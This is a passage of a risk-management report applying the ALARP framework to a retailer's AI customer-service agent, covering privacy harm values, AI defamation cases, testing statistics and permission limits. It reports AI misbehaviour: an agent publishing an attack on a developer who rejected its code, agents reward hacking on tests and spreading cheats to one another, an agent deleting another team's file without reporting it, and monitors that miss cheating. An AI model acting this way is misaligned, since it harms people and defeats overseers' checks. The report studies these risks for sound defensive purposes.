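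The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023) calls "zero tolerance" of risks to people's rights unrealistic and says the law does not require it. It says a firm should consider less risky alternatives in its impact assessment and explain why it rejected them, which is close to the ALARP test. The law's security duty also requires appropriate, not perfect, protection. HSE's framework already tolerates some risk of death, and life is surely as important a right as privacy, although an employer can still be prosecuted when someone dies. The ICO has been reviewing its AI guidance since a new data law passed in June 2025, so the wording may change.

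The case for a tolerable band seems stronger, but it applies only to accidents. It doesn't apply to an infringement that is certain to happen, such as giving the agent dates of birth it doesn't need, or to a fault that the retailer has found and left in place. If a court or the ICO finds an infringement, the retailer can't use its own bands as a defence.

### Putting a money value on lost privacy

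The retailer still needs a value for privacy when it weighs a control's cost against the harm the control prevents. Court awards are the most direct evidence. In Driver v Crown Prosecution Service (2022), a judge awarded £250 for what he called a very modest degree of distress.

*Danielle Raine v JD Wetherspoon Plc* (2025) concerned a much more serious disclosure. On Christmas Day 2018, Raine's violent ex-partner, in custody awaiting trial, rang the pub where she had once worked and pretended to be a police officer. The manager took Raine's mother's mobile number from a confidential file, and a colleague read it out to him. He rang during the family's Christmas lunch and threatened Raine. The High Court upheld an award of £4,500 because the incident had worsened her existing psychological problems.

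| Case | Sum | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | £250 awarded | One person's very modest distress |
| Farley | £1,250 claimed by each person | Misdirected pension statements |
| Raine | £4,500 awarded | Existing psychological problems made worse |

These sums leave out a lot of harm. A claimant must prove damage as well as an infringement, and in Farley the Court of Appeal held that people who fear misuse of their data can recover only if the fear is well founded. The court rejected a minimum level of seriousness, so small claims can succeed. But people who never learn of a disclosure don't sue, and courts don't compensate for harm that could have happened but didn't. Raine's ex-partner might have attacked her if he had been free and had obtained her address. For a risk of violence, the retailer should use HSE's values for injury and death.

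The value placed on each disclosure can decide whether a control is required. Suppose an identity check would stop five ordinary disclosures a year, and the retailer uses a disproportion factor of 5. At £250 per disclosure, the retailer would have to spend up to £6,250 a year on the check. At the £1,250 claimed in Farley, the limit would be £31,250. A check costing £15,000 a year would therefore be required only at the higher value.

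The ICO's scale covers a wider range of harm but doesn't give monetary values. The ICO designed it to rank complaints so that it could direct its limited resources. The scale also relies on what people report in their complaints, so the retailer can't use it to estimate how often a harm will occur.

Fines do provide figures, but they are a poor measure of what victims suffer, because they are penalties and regulators consider the organisation's conduct as well as the harm. The law firm Tozers' *Debunking Data Protection* describes a £7,500 fine for Central YMCA, a charity whose group email exposed the addresses of people likely to be living with HIV. That fine was less than twice what Raine alone received.

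In surveys and experiments, the value people place on privacy depends heavily on the question. In an experiment published in 2013, Alessandro Acquisti and two colleagues gave some shoppers an anonymous $10 gift card and offered to swap it for a $12 card that would track their purchases. About half kept the anonymous card. Other shoppers started with the $12 card, and only about a tenth gave up $2 to become anonymous. Both groups had the same choice, so neither result gives a reliable price for privacy. A shopper who values keeping a purchase history private at $2 may also value keeping an address private at far more.

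Breach-cost surveys produce the largest figures and are the least useful for this purpose. IBM's 2025 survey put the average cost of a data breach at $4.44 million, but that covers detection, notification, response and lost business, which are mainly losses to the firm. A breach that endangered one customer might barely affect those costs.

Better data may narrow these ranges. *Review of literature relevant to data protection harms*, which Plum Consulting wrote for the ICO, notes that the likelihood and severity of these harms are not always well understood. For now, the retailer can use court awards as a rough minimum for ordinary disclosures and test whether a higher value changes its decision. It shouldn't use any of these figures to set the boundaries of its bands.

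### Bands by type of data and number of people

The bands below cover one year of the agent's work. They use words where a number would suggest knowledge that the retailer doesn't have.

| What the agent reveals | Broadly acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's name, contact details and ordinary order, to a stranger | A handful of customers, each through a separate slip | More customers than employees expose now, or one fault that exposes customers in bulk |
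| Sensitive facts, such as a purchase that points to an illness | No realistic way for it to happen | More than an isolated case, or any case that reaches a group of people |
| The whereabouts or contact details of someone in danger, to the person they are avoiding | The agent cannot reveal the details to anyone | Any known way to get the details out of the agent |

Risks between the two columns are tolerable. Before launch, the retailer should decide what "a handful" means, perhaps five customers. It can't justify a precise limit in the third row, because it doesn't know how many of its customers are hiding from someone or how often anyone tries to find them.

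The number of people matters partly because a larger leak is more likely to include someone vulnerable. Suppose one customer in 500 is hiding from a violent person. If the agent exposes ten customers, there is about a 2 per cent chance that one of them is in hiding. If it exposes all 100,000, about 200 of them are in hiding. A bulk leak that anyone can search is also more dangerous than separate disclosures to strangers, because a violent ex-partner can look for one particular name.

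### Testing the bands on two disclosures

The first test case is an agent that shows one customer another customer's order. Retailers already make this kind of mistake without AI. *Complaint concerning H&M* (2022), from Sweden's data protection authority (IMY), describes a customer who found someone else's order details in a parcel, including that person's full name, address, email address and payment method (PayPal).

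Suppose, as before, that the retailer's agent exposes ten customers' records a year and its employees used to expose twenty. Ten is more than a handful but fewer than twenty, so the risk is tolerable. If one order in 50 reveals something sensitive, such as an illness, ten disclosures a year would include a sensitive one about every five years. That is an isolated case, but there is a realistic way for it to happen, so the risk of a sensitive disclosure isn't broadly acceptable.

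The retailer also has to find out why each disclosure happened. An employee putting the wrong slip in a parcel is probably a one-off mistake, but if the agent carries one customer's details into the next customer's conversation, the same fault could expose thousands of people. In that case, the first complaint may be the only warning of a bulk leak.

The second test is an agent that reveals a domestic abuse victim's address. The greater danger is that the abuser asks for the address, since a random mix-up is very unlikely to send it to them. An ex-partner may know the victim's date of birth and previous address, and perhaps the password to an account they once shared, so they could pass an identity check that would stop a stranger. If the agent would then tell them where the next parcel is going, the retailer has a known weakness that lets an abuser find a victim. That risk is unacceptable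 even if nobody has exploited the weakness yet.

The retailer can't excuse this by showing that its employees would make the same mistake. Wetherspoon trained its staff to recognise callers who impersonate authority figures, and they still gave out the number. The retailer has to change the agent before launch, for instance so that it asks callers to state the delivery address and never reveals it. If a customer has told the retailer that they are in danger, the agent should have no access to their address.

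### Damage to the firm's name and damage to a person

Firms often list "reputational harm" as a single risk, but it can mean damage to their own name or to somebody else's.

In February 2026 the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths drew bad publicity over its AI phone assistant, Olive. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) reports that callers heard Olive ramble about its mother. Woolworths explained that some responses about birthdays came from a prepared script, according to Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* (2026). The University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) treats the episode as a sign of deeper problems with the rollout. The callers mostly suffered a strange conversation, and the reputational harm fell on Woolworths itself.

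The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac alleges much more serious damage. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reports that an AI-generated search summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. A First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert after seeing the summary and later apologised publicly. MacIsaac is seeking at least $1.5 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. No court has yet tested his claims.

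An agent can also publish an attack by itself. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used charting library, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). It later backtracked and apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*. The retailer's agent could do similar damage if it had the tools to tell a courier or another shop that a customer was a fraudster.

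Courts have not settled who is liable for false statements by AI systems. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, reviews several disputes. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, and Walters could not show that OpenAI was negligent or that he was harmed. The activist Robby Starbuck settled a claim against Meta in August 2025. His claim against Google is going ahead after Google failed to end it in July 2026 (also reported in Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

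A Munich court took a stricter view than the Georgia court. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishing companies. Google had argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for the German broadcaster DW that the judges rejected this argument because the AI summary was a self-contained statement and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. Google said it would appeal. A retailer would be unwise to rely on a general warning that its agent makes mistakes, especially when the agent's message carries the retailer's name.

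The bands for damage to a person can follow the third row of the privacy table. The risk is broadly acceptable if the agent cannot accuse anyone of wrongdoing. It is unacceptable if the agent can send an accusation outside the firm before an employee has checked the evidence, because a correction may not reach everyone who read the accusation or restore what the person lost. An accusation that stays inside the firm falls between the two, since it can still do harm if, for example, a false fraud marker leads the retailer to refuse a customer's later refund requests.

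### Keeping the two accounts apart

Damage to the retailer's own reputation belongs with its other losses, under the limits its board sets, so it doesn't need these bands. Who is harmed also matters when the retailer decides whether to pay for a control.

HSE counts any benefit unrelated to health and safety as a saving. By analogy, the sales that a control protects by preventing bad publicity are subtracted from its cost. The disproportion factor applies only to harm to others, such as a customer whom the agent wrongly accuses.

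Suppose the retailer can add a filter that stops the agent making embarrassing remarks, or require a check by an employee before the agent reports a customer for fraud. The figures are yearly, and the disproportion factor is 5.

| | Filter for embarrassing remarks | Check before a fraud report |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Saving to the retailer | £25,000 | £2,000 |
| Harm to others prevented | £500 | £7,000 |
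| Total benefit | £25,500 | £9,000 |
| Net cost divided by harm to others prevented | 10 | 4 |

A firm that compared total benefits would choose the filter, ranking its own embarrassment above its customers' harm. With separate accounts, the retailer must pay for the fraud check, because its ratio of 4 is below the factor of 5, but may refuse the filter, whose ratio is 10. It can still buy the filter for commercial reasons, but not as a substitute for the fraud check.

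This mistake is easy to make because managers hear about a joke that spreads online within hours, while a wrongly accused customer's complaint may never reach them. With separate accounts, the retailer must enter a figure for the harm to that customer even if the story never becomes public.

After a leak, the retailer's managers may also argue that warning the affected customers would damage the brand. Sussex Police did write to the people whose pension statements had gone astray, and offered them fraud protection, which 37 accepted. If the retailer counted lost goodwill as a cost of such a warning, a more embarrassing leak would give it a stronger reason not to tell its customers. It should leave that loss out of the calculation, because the loss results from the leak, which the warning only discloses.

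## Estimating the risk an agent leaves

The bands and the cost comparisons both depend on how often the agent fails, and the retailer's failure rates so far have been invented. Before launch, a real firm has only test results, and it must use them to estimate the harm its agent will do in a year.

### From test results to yearly harm

For each kind of failure, the estimate is the product of three numbers:

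expected harm a year = failure rate per task × tasks a year × harm per failure

The estimate should count only the tasks in which the failure could happen. The agent can give wrong advice about a guarantee only when a customer asks about one, so the retailer should multiply by the number of guarantee questions, not by all 200,000 requests.

Suppose the agent answers 1,000 guarantee questions in a trial and gets 2 wrong. That is an error rate of 20 in 10,000, but with so few errors the rate depends heavily on luck, and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 72 in 10,000. The retailer is also unsure how many of these questions customers will ask and how much a wrong answer costs the customer.

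| | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 10,000 questions | 2.4 | 20 | 72 |
| Guarantee questions a year | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Loss per wrong answer | £20 | £50 | £200 |
| Expected loss a year | £72 | £2,000 | £36,000 |

The retailer's limits for losses it does not repay were £2,000 and £20,000 a year. The best estimate is therefore on the edge of the broadly acceptable region and the high estimate is well into the unacceptable region, so the trial has not settled which region the agent belongs in. Multiplying the three worst values overstates the range somewhat, since they are unlikely to occur at once. But the failure rate alone varies by a factor of 30, and more test questions would narrow that range.

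The harm per failure needs a range because it varies from trivial to terrible. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from people whose AI agents misbehaved. It grades 40.7 per cent of the incidents as negligible and 3.4 per cent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people probably post more often about dramatic failures, so the true mix may be milder. A firm should estimate the rate of severe failures separately, because an average would hide them.

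Some tools for assessing agents give each action a score. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) combines a language model's weighted judgements about an action into a number from 0 to 100, and suggests approving actions below 30 automatically and sending those above 60 to a person. A score like this can help a firm decide which actions to examine first, but it can't go into an ALARP calculation because it is neither a frequency nor a sum of money.

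### What a clean test supports

Often the trial finds no failures of a given kind, and the project team is tempted to enter zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately:

p ≈ ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

A firm that sees no failures in n runs can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them not to conclude from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless.

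| Clean runs | Failure rate is probably below | Failures a year this allows in 200,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 600 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 29,956 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A rate of 1 in 100 needs only 299, so ordinary testing is good at detecting frequent errors but often misses rare ones. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 1,000, a test of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used safety benchmark, will find no harmful answers 59 per cent of the time.

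For the worst harms, testing would take too many runs to be practical. The retailer decided that it could not defend ruining more than one customer in 2 million requests. It would need 6 million clean runs to support that limit, as many requests as it handles in 30 years.

Less testing is needed if the severe failure can happen in only a few situations. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that supporting a rate of 1 in a billion would take three billion clean runs of a program, and suggests formally proving that most inputs cannot cause a failure and testing only the rest. A retailer can do something similar, less rigorously, with permissions. Suppose its software lets the agent take a potentially ruinous action in only 1 in 1,000 requests. The agent can then be allowed to fail in up to 1 in 2,000 of those requests, and 6,000 clean runs of them would support that rate. This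 works only if the software blocks the action in all other requests and the share stays at 1 in 1,000.

The rule also assumes that runs are independent, but in test sets they rarely are. Testers tend to write a few hundred cases and generate variations on each, and an agent that handles one variation will probably handle the next. Kaur's approximate correction is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per case and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The retailer's 30,000 runs would count as about 8,800 independent runs, enough to support a rate of about 1 in 2,900.

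Agents that can see one another's work are a more serious problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If the retailer's agents read each other's notes on past cases, one bad shortcut could spread among them, and thousands of isolated test runs would not reveal it.

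A run also counts as clean only if the checker would have detected a failure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The American standards agency NIST presents its cheating figures as what its tool detected, "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". If the retailer's checker catches only half of all wrong refunds, the retailer needs 60,000 clean runs instead of 30,000. It can measure the checker's detection rate by planting known errors among the test records and counting how many the checker finds.

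One failure in 30,000 runs weakens the claim to about 1 in 6,300. Fixing the fault changes the agent, so the count should start again, even though the project team will want to rerun only the failed case and call the test clean.

### Why published failure rates do not transfer

Thirty thousand runs are expensive, so a firm may hope to use someone else's results. This is risky because published rates vary widely. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst result. In one example,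 an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

These estimates are uncertain. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5 a rate of 4.1 per cent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8. The tracker can therefore separate the best models from the worst, but it can't reliably rank models whose scores are close.

Rates change just as much when the model stays the same and the instructions change. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and found that stricter wording against cheating reduced it from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent on average, though four models cheated more under some of the stricter prompts. Earlier audits of such tasks had put cheating at 0.3 per cent of all logs or 3.4 per cent of successful runs. The audits covered different models and counted different things, so the figures aren't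 directly comparable, but a firm that had relied on either earlier figure would have expected much less cheating than Kouremetis found.

Small tests can also miss differences between models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compared models on huge numbers of variations of simple maths problems. On one type of problem, one model failed 0.0254 per cent of the time and another 0.0614 per cent, about two and a half times as often. Even the less reliable model would pass a 1,000-problem test without a failure more often than not.

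Kaur explains that each of these rates depends on the test cases, how testers try to provoke failures and how they score them, as well as on the model. A test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in live use unless there is reason to think the test cases resemble live ones. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Some difference is to be expected, because the benchmarks include deliberate attempts at misuse.

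The retailer should estimate its failure rate by taking a random sample of its past requests, running the agent on them with the tools and instructions it will have in production, and scoring the results by the harms in its own table. The estimate could still be off, because customers may write differently to an agent than they did to an employee. The tracker is useful for choosing which models to try, but Gray Swan's 0.8 per cent is the rate of cheating in its own scenarios, and the retailer needs the rate of wrong refunds in its shop. Multiplying 0.8 per cent by the retailer's 200,000 requests would therefore give a meaningless figure of 1,600 failures a year.

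Successful deliberate attacks don't occur at a stable rate, because an attacker who finds a weakness will use it again and tell others. A firm therefore can't estimate how many attacks will succeed in a year by multiplying the success rate per attempt by its yearly requests.

### How much testing is worth paying for

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, offer a way to decide when to stop testing. The group includes researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, HSE and several universities, but the paper is not HSE policy. They define model risk as the expected harm from a model's wrong or misused outputs, counting benefits as negative harm. A model whose outputs nobody acts on therefore carries no risk beyond its development cost.

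The example model sorts radiographs (X-ray images) of welds into four classes: no defect, cracking, porosity (gas bubbles in the metal) and lack of penetration (metal that did not fill the joint). It classified 231 of 246 test images correctly. Its 15 errors were nine defective welds classified as sound, five sound welds classified as defective, and one defective weld assigned the wrong kind of defect.

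They compare three strategies. Under the manual one, an inspector examines every image. Under the automated one, the firm repairs whatever the model flags. The hybrid strategy sends an image to an inspector only if the model reports cracking or lack of penetration, the two more dangerous defects. The costs they assume are:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Manual inspection of one image | £350 |
| Repairing porosity | £500 |
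| Repairing cracking | £1,000 |
| Repairing lack of penetration | £3,000 |
| Failure of a weld with unrepaired lack of penetration | Uncertain, averaging just under £100,000 |
| Failure of a weld with unrepaired cracking | Half of that |
| Failure of a weld with unrepaired porosity | A tenth of that |

The failure cost is an average over two kinds of failure. About three-quarters are minor, such as leaks, and cost around £50,000. The rest are major, such as ruptures, and cost far more.

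Multiplying each cost by the probability of the output that leads to it gives the expected cost per image:

| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The last row shows how the statistical method avoids the mistake of entering zero for an error that never occurred in testing. The model correctly identified all 60 welds with lack of penetration. The method starts by treating the four possible outputs as equally likely and then updates on the test results, which gives an expected miss rate of about 1 in 64. At nearly £100,000 per missed defect, that adds about £1,500 to the automated strategy's cost.

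The hybrid strategy is cheapest for sound welds and manual inspection is cheapest for every kind of defect, so the best choice depends on how common defects are. Compared with manual inspection, the hybrid saves about £306 on each sound weld and costs about £1,433 more on each porous one. If porosity is the only defect, the hybrid is cheaper on average once more than 82.4 per cent of welds are sound. With the same model, the threshold is 87.2 per cent for cracking and about 84.5 per cent for an equal mix of defects. Similarly, the retailer's agent might be the better choice in a quiet month but not in January, when a larger share of customers bring difficult returns.

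The hybrid does poorly on defects because an inspector sees an image only if the model raises an alarm. The inspector can therefore catch false alarms but not missed defects, which are the expensive errors. A firm that has employees check only the cases its agent flags will have the same problem.

Di Francesco and colleagues estimate what further testing is worth using value of information, the amount by which better knowledge is expected to reduce the cost of a decision. They draw many possible values for the model's reliability, consistent with the test results, and pick the cheapest strategy for each. The average of those costs is the firm's expected cost if it knew the model's reliability exactly. Subtracting that average from the cost of the best choice available today gives the most that testing could be worth, though real tests are worth less because they leave some uncertainty.

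For 100 radiographs of welds with lack of penetration, further testing is worth £5,107. For sound welds it is worth nothing, because no plausible result would change the choice of the hybrid. Testing is worth most for lack of penetration because the strategies have similar costs there. On the paper's average costs, automation would beat manual inspection for these welds if the model missed fewer than about 1 in 300. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 900 images with no misses, so 60 are too few. A firm testing an agent could likewise spend its budget on failures where a result might change the launch decision, even if it knows less about other failures.

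Their stopping rule, however, is weaker than ALARP. They say model risk has reached ALARP when further verification costs more than it saves, which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1. If all of the £5,107 represented harm to others and the factor were 3, the firm would have to keep testing at a cost of up to about £15,300. The calculation also adds the firm's repair bills to the consequences of a rupture, so it can't apply a factor to harm to others alone. A low total cost does not show that the risk to any one person is below the unacceptable limit.

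They also assume that human inspectors never make mistakes. They call this unrealistic but chose it as the hardest standard for the model to meet. The method works equally well with real error rates. If inspectors made mistakes, the manual strategy would cost more, and the hybrid could be the better choice even where defects are more common.

### When an estimate expires

A chemical plant may need the periodic review called for in R2P2 only every few years. An agent can change overnight, so its owner needs to review the estimate after certain events as well as on fixed dates. Di Francesco and colleagues name three such events: monitoring results, model retraining and operational changes that undermine the original assumptions.

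| Trigger | What becomes doubtful | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | The failure rate and the harm per failure | Repeat the trial |
| A new tool, permission or set of instructions | Which failures can happen, and how often | List the failures again and retest the tasks affected |
| New kinds of customer or request | The mix and number of tasks | Draw new test cases from recent requests |
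| More failures in live use than expected | The whole estimate | Find the cause, and restrict the agent meanwhile |
| A better or cheaper control | Whether the residual risk is still ALARP | Compare cost and benefit again |
| A fixed date, perhaps every six months | Anything that has changed gradually | Check every assumption in the estimate |

A new model version is the most awkward trigger for reassessment because the deployer may not choose when it comes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications run on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. The deployer therefore can't assume it is still running the system it assessed. Whether the provider has to warn its customers depends largely on their contract.

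A better model isn't necessarily less risky. AISI warns that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models could find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect. After a model update, the retailer should therefore re-estimate the harm per failure, even if the failure rate in its trial is unchanged.

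Before launch, the retailer should set the monitoring trigger as a number of failures per month, or managers will explain away each bad month. Suppose it expects 20 failures a year, fewer than two a month. At that rate, six or more failures would occur by chance in less than one month in a hundred, so six is a reasonable point at which to stop and investigate.

Live use also produces evidence much faster than a trial. The agent handles about 33,000 requests in two months, and if somebody checks them all and finds no failures, that supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Customers bear the risk while the retailer collects this evidence, so live use does not replace testing before launch, and there is a reason to start with a small share of requests. Even live use is too slow for rarer failures, because supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 18 months of fully checked requests,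 and the model will probably have changed by then. The retailer needs controls for these failures that work however often the model errs, such as removing the permission that makes the failure possible.

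## Good practice for agents and narrower permissions

A retailer that wants its controls to work however often its agent errs should start with relevant good practice, as HSE does. Plenty of guidance has now been written for agents, but most of it is less than a year old, and none comes from a regulator that enforces the ALARP duty.

### What the guidance asks for

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises firms to give an agent only the tools and data its task needs. It recommends enforcing this in software, so that the agent cannot call a forbidden tool, instead of telling the agent not to. IMDA launched the framework in January 2026 and revised it in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to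 Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA also tells firms to determine whether the residual risk is "of a tolerable level and can be accepted". It doesn't explain how to decide that, but a firm might use HSE's framework to do so.

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain are more cautious in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). They advise firms never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that would exclude the retailer's agent, which reads customer records and pays out money.

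The World Economic Forum adds a written authorisation for each deployment. The authorisation lists what the agent may do, may do only under certain conditions, and may never do, and every limit needs a technical means of enforcement. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, mainly contributes lists of threats. Both IMDA and the six agencies refer firms to those lists when they work out how someone might attack an agent.

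NIST's guidance on agents is still incomplete. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project adapts an existing catalogue of security controls to AI, which US agencies must now call "super intelligence" under an executive order of September 2026. In October, the versions for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals. NIST was also still publishing a series of blog posts on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) was the second in the series. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, is more finished and sets out ten voluntary practices. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to firms that deploy them.

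ONR designed its ranking of good practice for safety law, so it applies to a refund agent only by analogy. The likely positions are:

| Guidance | Position in ONR's ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Six agencies' joint guidance | Third | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is a co-author, but it does not enforce the duty |
| IMDA's framework | Third, with less weight in Britain | It is voluntary guidance from another country's government |
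| NIST, NSA and CISA's key practices | Third, where relevant | They come from government bodies but are aimed mainly at developers |
| OWASP's lists | Third | They come from an industry body and describe threats more than controls |
| World Economic Forum's playbook | Third at most | The Forum calls it an early contribution towards a standard |
| NIST's controls for agents | None yet | They are only proposals |

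For customers' personal data the ICO is the regulator, so its guidance would rank second.

Guidance for deployers is most consistent on least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the access its task requires. The rule predates agents, and the six agencies list it among the ordinary security measures a firm should have in place before adopting them. The retailer can therefore treat least privilege as relevant good practice and adopt it without a cost-benefit calculation. It can't reject the rule on the grounds that agents are too new for good practice to exist.

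There is less agreement on how far to take the rule. IMDA illustrates its framework with case studies, but each describes only one company's arrangements. The six agencies describe the relevant standards as immature. The retailer would still have to justify in detail any departure from the agencies' advice on low-risk tasks. Its best argument would probably be that narrow permissions make the task low-risk. This is plausible for small refunds on verified orders, but much less so for unrestricted access to customer records.

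### The order of controls

Safety engineers rank controls by how they work. ONR's first preference is to eliminate the hazard, for example by replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that doesn't burn. Its second is to reduce the hazard, perhaps by storing less of a dangerous chemical. If the hazard remains, ONR prefers robust engineered protection to administrative controls such as operating instructions and training. It also prefers measures that protect everyone to those that protect one person at a time. Britain's health and safety regulations include the general principles behind this order.

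| Step | What it could mean for the retailer's agent |
|---|---|
| Eliminate | Use a fixed script instead of an agent, or give the agent no tool for closing accounts |
| Reduce | Cap refunds, and show the agent one customer's record at a time |
| Engineer | Have ordinary software block forbidden actions, or have a guardrail model screen proposed ones |
| Rely on procedures | Instruct the agent to follow the refund policy, or have an employee approve its actions |

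A written instruction to an agent ranks lowest among the controls because it is like an operating procedure that the agent may not follow. IMDA warns that safeguards in an agent's instructions can be bypassed or "forgotten". A guardrail model is harder to rank. It is an engineered protection, but it is less robust than a fixed rule because it makes mistakes.

Limits on what an agent can do rank above checks on what it does because the protection they give doesn't depend on how often the agent errs. Suppose a check catches 95 per cent of wrongful account closures. If the agent attempts 20 a year, one gets through. If a model update or an attack raises that to 2,000, 100 get through, even though the check still catches 95 per cent. An agent with no tool for closing accounts closes none in either case.

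Limits on an agent's permissions are also easier to test than the agent's reliability. Showing that an agent errs less than once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 runs without an error. A software rule that rejects every request to close an account responds the same way however the agent words the request, so a few tests can show that it works.

This order of preference has exceptions. IMDA accepts that a model can be the best safeguard when fixed rules can't define the harm, as with abusive language. Removing a tool can also move a risk elsewhere. If the agent can't close accounts, employees will have to, and they will sometimes close the wrong one. The retailer should count those errors when it estimates how much risk the limit removes.

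### What each limit prevents

The table assumes that each limit works as designed.

| Limit | Failures it rules out | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Access only to the current customer's record | Looking up the wrong customer, and bulk leaks from the database | An impostor who passes the identity check can see that record |
| Read-only tools | Wrongly closed accounts, altered details and deleted data | Leaks and bad advice |
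| Spending caps | Refunds above the cap and runaway totals | Wrong refunds below the cap, and refusals of refunds that are due |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a lost or stolen key after it expires | Misuse while the key is valid |
| Sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent's work | Damage to systems outside it | Damage through any connection the firm leaves open |
| Reversible actions | Permanent loss from a closure or deletion that somebody notices in time | Disclosures, and errors that nobody notices |
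| Separating untrusted input from sensitive tools | Instructions hidden in a message that trigger a payment | False information in an otherwise valid request |

None of these limits prevents the agent from wrongly refusing a refund, because it needs no special permission to say no.

**Access to records.** The retailer's software, not the agent, should decide whose record the agent sees. When a customer logs in, the software can attach that person's customer number to every search and give the agent no way to enter another. IMDA's rule of thumb is that nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This leads to the same design, since a customer may see only their own record.

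The software also has to check permissions at every request. The six agencies describe a hypothetical support system that checks permissions once, at start-up, and then reuses the result. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can reach account functions, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Some firms go further and hide the data from the agent. In one of IMDA's case studies, the Hong Kong data privacy company Terminal 3 runs its monthly payroll with an agent that never sees a salary or a bank account number. The agent works with reference codes, while a secure hardware environment holds the real data, does the calculations and blocks any action outside the limits the human resources director has set.

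The retailer could use a simpler version for addresses. Its agent could send a replacement "to the address on file" without being able to read that address. This would protect a customer hiding from a violent ex-partner even if the ex-partner passed the identity check, as long as no other tool, such as parcel tracking, revealed the destination.

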